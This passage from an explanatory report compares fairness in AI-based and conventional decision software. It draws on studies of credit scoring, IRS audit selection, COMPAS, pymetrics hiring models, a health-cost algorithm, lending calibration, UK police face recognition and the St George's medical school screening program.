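They measured accuracy mainly by the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority mortgage applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The gap by income was larger, with an AUC of 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for the poorest quarter.

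Blattner and Nelson then trained their own models on 364,979 applicants. They compared a logit with a random forest and with XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each built to correct the errors of those before it.

| AUC for | Logit | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-minority applicants | 0.835 | 0.879 | 0.887 |
| Minority applicants | 0.786 | 0.833 | 0.840 |
| Gap by minority status | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
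| Higher-income applicants | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Low-income applicants | 0.756 | 0.809 | 0.814 |
| Gap by income | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

The flexible models were more accurate for every group. XGBoost ranked minority applicants slightly more accurately than the logit ranked non-minority applicants. But the accuracy gap between minority and non-minority applicants barely changed, and the gap between income groups shrank by at most about a tenth. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of flexibility, because the logit used 35 variables that the researchers picked by hand, while the other models used all 219.

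Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group to test whether sharing one model caused the gap, and gave both groups equal weight in training to test whether the larger group's size caused it. Neither change made a noticeable difference. With separate XGBoost models, the AUC was 0.887 for non-minority applicants and 0.839 for minority applicants, almost exactly as before. The separate models also relied on much the same variables, which suggests that a missed payment or a high card balance means about the same thing in both groups. The sample was very large, with more than 80,000 minority applicants. Group size might well matter for a small bank with a few hundred such records.

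The main problem was in the credit files. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which makes later behaviour harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types by length, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. Differences in the mix of file types accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap between minority and non-minority applicants, and 53% of the gap between income groups.

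The remaining gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Payday lenders often do not report to the main credit bureaus, so Blattner and Nelson added data on payday loans, but this did not help. They propose that minority and low-income households may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict with any model, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

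Noisy credit records strongly affect who gets a loan. In Blattner and Nelson's simulation of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for all groups roughly halved the differences in approval rates. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people who would already have been profitable to approve. Refused applicants' files also stay short, which makes their next scores noisy too. Better software cannot add the missing records, but lenders could report more kinds of payment or lend more often to people with short files.

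### Reconciling the credit studies

Fuster and colleagues found that machine learning widened a gap, while Blattner and Nelson found that it left one almost unchanged. But Fuster and colleagues measured whether each borrower's predicted risk went up or down, while Blattner and Nelson measured how well a model ranked people within each group. If a new model raised every prediction in group B by one percentage point, all of B's members would look riskier, but their ranking, and therefore B's AUC, would stay the same.

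A better ranking can cause the kind of change Fuster and colleagues observed. To become more accurate, a model must raise some people's estimated risk and lower others'. Accuracy can improve equally for two groups even if estimated risk falls for most of one group and only half of the other. In the example with two warning signs, the flexible model is exactly right about both groups, yet more members of A than of B benefit from it.

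Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reached a more favourable conclusion about machine learning. They compared their own model of consumer default with a widely used credit score and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those it rated poorly. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it performed better with low-quality data, and it also improved these groups' standing. The higher accuracy fits Blattner and Nelson's results, in which XGBoost also predicted minority applicants' behaviour much better than VantageScore did. The improved standing is harder to reconcile with Fuster and colleagues' findings. One likely reason for the difference is that a commercial credit score has its own choice of data and target, so replacing it changes more than the flexibility of the model.

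The details of training can matter as much as the type of model. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) tested several models on a database of retail borrowers for differences between men and women. When the models could not use gender, most passed on every measure, meaning that any difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the highly non-linear machine-learning models still failed. The outcome depended heavily on training settings, such as how large a decision tree may grow, so two banks could train the same type of model on the same data and one could pass while the other failed.

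Hurlin and colleagues also looked for the variables responsible for the failures. Some were closely related to gender or default, but others were only weakly related to either, and a compliance officer looking for obvious proxies would probably have missed them. In some cases, giving every applicant the same value for a single variable was enough for the model to pass while remaining about as accurate as before.

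### Tax audits and the choice of target

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about one tax return in 200. It does not collect data on race, and it has said that it ignores race and place of residence when it selects returns. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. The data covered about 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits.

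The estimate is a range because the researchers had to infer race too. They used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black, and then estimated the disparity in two ways. One method counts a person with a 30% probability as 30% of a Black taxpayer and 70% of a non-Black one. This blurs the two groups, so it understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black neighbours with similar names. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates across these probabilities and compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. It overstates the gap if people with distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods face more audits for some other reason, such as low income. Elzayn and colleagues checked both errors against about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose voter registration included their race. The errors were in the expected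 directions, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audits EITC claimants more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. This did not fully explain the gap, because among claimants alone, Black taxpayers were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited. Differences in unpaid tax did not explain the gap among claimants either. Elzayn and colleagues divided claimants into ten bands by how much tax they had underreported, and Black claimants had a higher audit rate in every band.

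To find the cause, the researchers simulated other ways of selecting returns. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which show what the IRS would have found among people it had no reason to suspect. When the simulated system looked for wrongly claimed credits, as the main IRS program for EITC claimants did, it selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others. When it looked for the largest total of unpaid tax, it selected them at a lower rate.

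This is because the two targets pick out different mistakes. Suppose one claimant receives $3,000 too much in credits for a nephew who lived elsewhere for most of the year. Another hides $40,000 of business income, and so avoids $8,000 in tax and receives $2,000 too much in credits. A system that looks for wrongly claimed credits ranks the first claimant higher, by $3,000 to $2,000, while one that looks for all unpaid tax ranks the second higher, by $10,000 to $3,000. Elzayn and colleagues found that the claimants who underreported most tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately non-Black, while returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the complicated rules on who may claim a child.

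Changing the target would recover more unpaid tax from the same number of audits, but each audit would cost more, since checking a business takes longer than asking for proof of a child's address. A budget cut could therefore push the IRS towards the target with the larger racial disparity, even if nobody at the agency wanted that result.

The prediction model probably contributed too, because the actual disparity was larger than differences in wrongly claimed credits would justify. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the available data, such as child custody records, may predict errors better for one group than for another. They could not publish details of the model, so this part of their explanation is tentative.

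### Written or learned?

The system that produced this disparity, the Dependent Database, flagged returns using rules, heuristics and several confidential risk scores. It then selected returns automatically, with no examiner reviewing the choice. About three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited in 2014 came from this program. Elzayn and colleagues mention having seen the training data for EITC audits, which suggests that the IRS had fitted at least one of the scores to past cases. If so, the program counts as AI-based software in the sense used here, though much of it consisted of written rules.

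The disparity is therefore not a clear example of either AI bias or bias in conventional software. Officials had decided to pursue wrongly claimed credits, and a program made only of written rules could have been designed for the same aim and produced a similar result. The simulations still selected EITC claimants, but changing the target of the selection reversed the racial gap. No change of model in the credit studies had such an effect.

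### Simple and flexible models for choosing audits

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) varied both the model and the target, and studied income instead of race. Vertical equity is the principle that a policy should take proper account of relevant differences between people, such as income. In the random audits, the share of taxpayers who understated their tax rose with income, and the largest errors were in the top tenth. Yet after 2010 the IRS audited people with incomes of roughly $7,000 to $26,000 at a higher rate than any higher-income tenth of the population.

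One possible explanation was that the IRS used outdated models. It has used statistical models to select returns since the 1970s, historically a form of linear discriminant analysis. Like logistic regression, this method adds up weighted features, with the weights chosen to best separate compliant from non-compliant taxpayers. Black and colleagues trained such a model on the random audits, along with a random forest and a gradient-boosted model from the same family as XGBoost. For each model, they selected the 0.644% of taxpayers it ranked highest, about 1.1 million people, and compared this selection with the one they would have made if they had known exactly how much everyone owed.

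| Model | What it predicts | Tax recovered | Audits that found no significant error | Overlap with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Chance of an error | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | 9% |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | Chance of an error | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | 0% |
| Random forest | Size of the error | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | 23% |
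| Gradient boosting | Size of the error | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | 22% |

Audit rates rose roughly with income under both the older, simpler model and a logistic regression. When the target was the chance of an error of at least $200, the flexible models shifted audits away from the rich. The random forest selected almost only people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top fifth. It was much better at its task, with only 3.5% of its audits finding no significant error, but it recovered half as much tax as the simpler model.

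A model that predicts the chance of an error can do well by finding people who are almost certain to have made a small mistake. Suppose one taxpayer has a 97% chance of owing another $1,000, and a richer one has a 60% chance of owing another $20,000. This model ranks the first taxpayer higher. A model that predicts the amount owed ranks the second higher, because the expected sums are $970 and $12,000. The more accurately a model predicts the chance of an error, the more often it ranks taxpayers like the first above taxpayers like the second.

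When Black and colleagues had the same flexible methods predict the size of the error, audits shifted strongly towards people with high incomes, and the tax recovered with the random forest more than tripled. But between a fifth and a quarter of the audits now fell on people who had made no significant error, and the cost to the IRS rose from $0.08 billion to about $0.5 billion. If the IRS chose audits only to recover the most tax per dollar spent, nearly all of them would fall on people with low incomes, because it can check their returns cheaply by mail.

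Technical corrections for fairness helped much less than changing the target. The researchers forced the random forest to find non-compliant taxpayers at the same rate in every income group. This moved some audits away from poorer people, but the model still selected too few of the richest, and the tax recovered fell from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion.

The comparison supports the claim that AI-based software is more prone to unfairness only for the badly chosen target, where replacing a simple model with a flexible one made the audits less equitable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems on simple rules are consistent with this result. Black and colleagues did not train a simple model to predict the better target, the size of the error, so their results do not show whether flexibility would have helped or harmed in that case.

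### COMPAS against two features

The first widely known dispute of this kind was over COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica examined its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, but fewer than a quarter of the white ones. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims could be true, as in the loan example in the first section.

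In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared a much simpler model with COMPAS on the same records. Their logistic regression used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. It also wrongly labelled Black defendants as future reoffenders much more often than white defendants, by about the same margin as COMPAS. A more flexible learned model with seven features was no more accurate than the two-feature model.

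At the time, many people thought Dressel and Farid's study compared a sophisticated algorithm with a trivial one. If Rudin is right that experts designed COMPAS by hand, the study also compared conventional software with a model that had learned from data, and neither was clearly fairer. This is useful evidence against the idea that learning from data always adds unfairness, but it concerns one secret formula in one county, and the study judged both methods by recorded arrests rather than crimes.

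Language models differ because they apply associations from their training text to the records a user gives them. Yanchen Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in 2023 on standard tables of personal data, including the COMPAS records. Its results differed more between groups than those of random forests and small neural networks, even after the researchers gave it examples from the data or trained it further on them. A bank that pastes loan applications into a language model thus adds a source of bias that a logistic regression fitted to its own loans does not have. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and later chat models have favoured women and Black candidates in hiring tests, so the direction of that bias may have changed.

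## Audits of AI systems in use

In the comparisons on shared data, researchers built most of the models themselves. Audits of systems in use examine software that employers, hospitals, lenders and the police ran, including the effects of choices that vendors never published. These audits show what happened to real people, but most cover a single AI system and don't compare it with a conventional program that did the same job.

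### A hiring vendor's models, job by job

The first large independent audit of hiring algorithms in use examined pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. The audit, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

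Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each model, the employer chose at least 50 current employees in the role, and pymetrics trained the model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. The training data therefore reflected whom the employer had already hired and kept. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend about 42% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because a position drew about 2,400 applications and staff could not read them all. They did not see the employers' final decisions.

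Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3, or about 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics reached the same conclusion in an earlier study.

US guidelines, however, apply the test to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this for Black applicants at 772 positions that had at least 30 applicants of known race. At 136 of them (17.6%), the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. With so many tests, some positions will fail by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. That left 82 positions (10.6%) with adverse impact against Black applicants.

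These 82 positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of the positions tested had adverse impact, and 14.74% of their applications went to those positions. If both groups' applications to the positions had passed at the most favoured group's rate, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed. Only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants.

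### How pooling hid the disparity

Pooling hides a disparity when differences in opposite directions cancel out. The invented figures below give the same overall ratio as the pymetrics data.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 72 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 36 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 |
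| Both jobs together | 108 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.90 |

A Black applicant who wants to work in finance gains nothing from the warehouse's higher rate.

Pooling can also hide a disparity when no job favours Black applicants. Suppose a system recommends 90% of white applicants and 81% of Black applicants for one job, and 50% and 35% for another. If half of the white applicants and four-fifths of the Black applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled rates are 70% and 72%, so Black applicants appear slightly ahead.

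This matters for regulation because New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, and the example calculation in its official guidance appears to merge data from different positions and employers. A vendor could pass such an audit even if many of its models would fail when audited separately. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), one of the researchers recalled expecting pymetrics to be an example of best practice because its published audits, which used aggregated data, had shown no measurable bias.

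The company had also tried to remove bias from every model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The games did not collect names, schools or other obvious signs of race. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed the models, so they do not know why adverse impact appeared anyway. One possible reason is that a model can treat groups equally in the sample used to check it but unequally among later applicants.

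### What the hiring audit can be compared with

The audit did not compare the AI tools with a conventional screening method. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, states that the tools "increase racial bias", but showing an increase would have required results from recruiters or a written checklist for the same applicants.

The closest comparison is a 2022 study in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. This is lower than the 10.6% found by Bommasani and colleagues, but they compared selection rates among real applicants, who may have differed in ways that mattered for the job, while Kline and colleagues compared responses to equally appealing applications. Some of the 108 companies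 probably used screening software too.

Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have performed, so they cannot say whether the models chose good employees or whether a fairer method would have worked as well. In US law, adverse impact can start an investigation, but an employer may still be able to justify the selection method. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, and the most common city in the data was London, so the US standard is often only a point of comparison.

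About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers expect their totals to be too low as a result, because they could not count affected applicants of unknown race and had to leave out positions with too little data. The rates could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differed from those who did not.

### Repeated rejection of the same people

When many employers buy software from the same vendor, an applicant may get much the same judgement from each of them. Bommasani and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture. They tested its effects by following people who applied for several jobs.

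Of the 35,712 people who applied for exactly four positions, the models rejected about 10% every time. If each position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants independently of the others, only about 3% of people would have been rejected from all four (0.418⁴). The researchers did this calculation more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate, and again found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and the models rejected 4% of them, or about 21 people, every time.

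The models had overlapping inputs because twelve of the games were the same for every position and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect a person's applications throughout that period. In rare cases, companies used the same model. This was true of 42 models, and an applicant rejected by one of them at the first company would get the same score at the second.

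For comparison, the researchers analysed data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, in which the employers did not share one vendor. Across all set sizes, the rates of repeated rejection differed from those expected under independent decisions by no more than chance would explain. For sets of ten applications, independence predicted that 6.4% would get no callback, and the actual figure was 3.2%.

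This contrast is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, so the experiment had no weak candidates for every employer to reject, but real applicants vary. If half of them had an 80% chance of passing any screening and the other half had a 40% chance, four recruiters working independently would all reject 6.6% of these people, while a calculation based on the average pass rate of 60% would predict only 2.6%. Some of the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore reflect differences between applicants that separate recruiters would also have noticed.

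Sharing a model can still add a risk, because every recruiter who relies on it repeats the same mistakes. If ten recruiters each make different mistakes, a good applicant whom one of them misjudges has nine more chances. Sharing a written checklist carries the same risk as sharing a model. The separate models that pymetrics trained for different jobs probably gave applicants more varied results than a single checklist would have.

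To see whether the rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and obtained results for 939. At least 52 models recommended each of them. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had faced. Under this limit, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. About 84% of the people in the data had submitted only one application.

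The audit depended on the vendor's cooperation. The agreement let pymetrics review a draft for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not block the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that publishing such results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU has done for very large online platforms.

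### The health-cost algorithm

In the best-known audit, from 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the health systems treated that prediction as a measure of need. Because less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost.

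*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) reports that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. A model retrained to predict illness would probably have closed less of the gap, because its predictions would contain errors.

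A written rule with the same target would probably have had much the same effect. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One has a regular doctor and medical bills of $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and has bills of $7,000. The rule "enrol everyone whose bills exceeded $10,000" would enrol only the first. A rule based on the number of serious illnesses would enrol both, as would a model that predicted illness accurately.

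Anyone reading the written rule can see that it counts bills, but a nurse who sees only a "risk score" could easily take it for a measure of illness. A hospital could discover the problem just by asking the vendor what the model predicted, without having to understand the model's calculations.

### A lender that misjudged two groups in opposite directions

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a US online platform whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The main data covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. US law bars such lenders from collecting applicants' race or sex, so the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names.

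The audit compared profits across groups of borrowers. A lender that estimates risk correctly charges risky borrowers enough extra interest to cover their defaults, so in a competitive market it should earn about the same return on every group. If it earns less on one group, it has probably charged that group too little for its risk. Default rates are a less reliable test, because a group with more risky members can default more often even if the lender has priced every loan correctly.

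The platform earned an annual return of 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. By this test, Black borrowers and men got relatively cheap loans, and women paid too much.

Coots and colleagues considered other explanations. The lender might have accepted lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and its profit targets for them were among the highest. Black borrowers and men might also have been better at turning down expensive offers, but similar gaps remained when the researchers simulated everyone accepting the loan they first asked for.

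They traced at least part of the gap to poor calibration. The lender withheld its risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or gender. This model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but it clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The lender's interest rates showed the same pattern. At any one rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

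Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected its calibration but reduced approvals for Black borrowers by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Approvals rose by 1.5 points for women and fell by 0.5 points for men.

A small example shows why approvals for Black borrowers fell. Suppose 75 white and 25 Black applicants have identical credit files, but 10% of the white applicants and 14% of the Black applicants would default. A model that cannot use race predicts the average default risk, 11%, for everyone, so a lender that refuses anyone above 12% approves them all. A model that uses race predicts 10% for the white applicants and 14% for the Black applicants, so the same lender refuses every Black applicant.

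Coots and colleagues do not know why borrowers from different groups carry different risks when their credit files are the same. One explanation they suggest is that some borrowers have less access to relatives or friends who can help in a bad month, which no credit file records. Using race to correct the predictions would be illegal in the United States and, like the more accurate mortgage models, could make Black applicants bear the effects of past discrimination. However, ignoring gender makes women pay more than their own risk justifies.

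Someone who checked only the model's overall accuracy would have missed the whole problem. The model's AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy that Blattner and Nelson used, was 0.665 without race and gender and 0.667 with them.

A hand-written scorecard would have the same limitation, because any rule that gives identical files identical scores will misestimate the risk of groups that differ in ways the files do not show. Coots and colleagues cite research in which ordinary credit scores also underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. The audit therefore gives little reason to think that the lender's AI caused the miscalibration. The audit is also compatible with the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, which compared one model's predictions with another's rather than with what borrowers repaid.

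The results cover only the pricing of loans that one lender made. They would not reveal discrimination by a lender that rejected creditworthy Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly. Estimating race from names and addresses also puts some borrowers in the wrong group, so the real gaps may be larger.

### Police face recognition

British police use AI to identify people in photographs. No hand-written program does this job, so auditors can compare algorithms and settings with each other but cannot determine whether conventional software would have been fairer.

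An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, and the software compares it with photographs of people the police have detained and lists the most similar faces. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million of these photographs. A setting called the match threshold determines how similar a face must be to appear on the list.

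The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the algorithm behind these searches, supplied by Cognitec. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men. The database included the volunteer's photograph in some searches but not in others, where any result was a false match.

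| Group | Correct match found, threshold 0.9 | False match, threshold 0.9 | Correct match found, threshold 0.8 | False match, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 97.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 0% | 99.2% | 5.5% |
| White | 91.3% | 0% | 98.7% | 0.04% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 0% | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0% | 98.6% | 0.1% |
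| White men | 90.5% | 0% | 98.8% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, about one search in ten for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a false match, compared with one in a thousand for a white woman. Grouping all Black subjects together would have hidden how many of the false matches involved women. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false matches, but the software then missed 13% of the Black people who were in the database, 9% of the white people and 2% of the Asian people.

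People choose the threshold, and the police had a reason to prefer a low one. The Home Office reports that the setting in use finds the correct match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, that rate required a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained when a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the version they knew was biased.

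A false match harms the person whose photograph is in the database, who may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the submitted picture, so each group's risk also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated each group's share of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.7, assuming that searches followed the pattern of arrests. Among the six combinations of ethnicity and sex, Black women made up about 1% of arrests but would make up 9% of these false matches. Asian men made up about 7% of arrests and would make up 27% of the false matches. These shares would differ in the real database, which is not balanced between groups.

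Error rates may well be higher in real searches. The police database is about 100 times as large as the test database, and every additional photograph is another chance of a false match. The volunteers' pictures were also generally good, whereas police inspectors found that some officers had submitted images that were blurred or showed several faces.

Face searches of the database began in 2013, and the Home Office upgraded the system in 2021. It commissioned the test in late 2023 and published the results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The biased AI system stayed in use for years. The laboratory measured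 the bias by running searches and counting errors, which someone could have done much earlier, so the complexity of the model was not the main obstacle to detecting it.

Other algorithms appear to do better at suitable settings. The Home Office has chosen a replacement from Idemia, and its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test states that the new algorithm can be highly accurate at settings with no significant differences between groups, but gives no error rates by group. For live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences at thresholds of 55 and 63. The laboratory also examined a threshold of 50, but the summary does not give the result. An earlier test of a third algorithm found more false matches for Black subjects at low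 thresholds, according to Biometric Update.

With the Cognitec algorithm at a threshold of 0.85, the false match rate was 0.6% for Black subjects and 0% for white subjects. The laboratory considered this difference too small to be statistically significant in a test of this size, but that does not rule out a real difference. A gap of that size could affect many people over thousands of searches a month.

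The police also rely on human checks. Under Home Office rules, a trained operator and an investigator must both look at a possible match, and they must find other evidence before acting on it. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know these rules and that some had not made enough further enquiries, and warned that such errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, citing the Guardian). Police and crime commissioners had said after the laboratory's test that they knew of no individual whom the bias had harmed, but they attributed this more to luck than to design (Quinn, *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*).

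## Unfair outcomes from conventional software

Auditors of AI systems have rarely had a conventional program to compare them with. Most evidence about unfairness in conventional software comes from inquiries, court cases and medical research, which tend to examine one program after something has gone wrong.

### A medical school's screening program

In the late 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London received roughly 2,000 applications a year for about 150 places. Staff did most of the selection on written applications alone. They rejected about three-quarters of the applicants at that stage, then made offers to around 70% of those they interviewed.

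Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, thought a computer could do this first screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how they chose, wrote a program that imitated them and kept adjusting it. By 1979 its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

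The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It then gave worse scores to women and to people it classed as "non-Caucasian", whatever their academic record. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) gives 60 as the upper limit for non-Caucasian applicants in one year, so the figure is better read as a maximum than as a yearly count. If 60 people missed interviews and would have done as well as those interviewed, about 42 of them lost an offer.

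IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could carry a 15-point penalty and that women received an average penalty of three points. It attributes these figures to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who saw the program running, recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that he asked an administrator to enter the same applicant twice. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, enough for an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference is consistent with the Commission's figures.

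The difference of 18 points equals 15 plus 3. But in Collier's account a high score counted against the applicant, so the program must have added penalty points, not deducted them. Collier is probably right about the direction, because he watched the score change on the screen. His check was a paired test, the method researchers now use on language models.

Franglen did by hand much of what a training program does. He compared his program's output with past decisions, which served as labels, and changed the rules until the two matched. According to IEEE Spectrum, he told colleagues that the rules on names and birthplaces came from data on earlier admissions. As far as these accounts show, a person wrote the rules without using machine learning, so this was conventional software, although the AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 43*.

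Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected the panel's. For the same reason, testing it against the panel could not reveal the bias. If the penalties denied 60 people an interview, removing the penalties would have given those 60 an interview and, with a fixed number of interviews, denied one to 60 others. That would have changed 120 of 2,000 decisions, or 6%. Most of these changes would have gone against the panel's choices, so a fairer program would have looked less accurate.

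### Who knew what the program did

Anyone with access to the program could have found the rules on names and sex, but the Commission found that many staff had no idea what the program contained, and that those who did had failed to report the bias. According to Younge, the school said in its defence that it had not known about the racial element and that it had never come up in reviews of the program.

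Collier's account makes that defence hard to accept for the institution as a whole. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, objected internally that the program discriminated. According to a confidential memo that Collier quotes, Evans's manager told him to keep the matter quiet, partly so that Collier would not hear of it. When Collier asked how the school selected students, the dean said Collier would not understand the computer program.

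Someone who looked only at the student body would have rated St George's fairer than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that many non-Caucasian applicants got the grades they needed and entered through clearing, which fills leftover places after exam results come out. Clearing accounted for 37% of non-Caucasian entrants and 11% of Caucasian ones.

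Collier discovered the program in November 1986, when he walked past an open door and saw Evans using it. The next day he and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist and fellow senior lecturer, wrote to the Commission, which concluded in February 1988 that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected. Collier writes that colleagues ostracised him, but the university's tribute *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke* now credits the two men with prompting the inquiry that changed its admissions.

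The program also provided proof of the discrimination. John Wrench, writing in *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain* (1993), edited by Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks, calls St George's a rare case in which discrimination by the gatekeepers to higher education could be proved, and notes that bias is easier to identify in a computer program than in human thought. Medical schools whose assessors still read every form had nothing comparable to inspect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues later made the same point in favour of trained models, but the evidence at St George's came from written rules.

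### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

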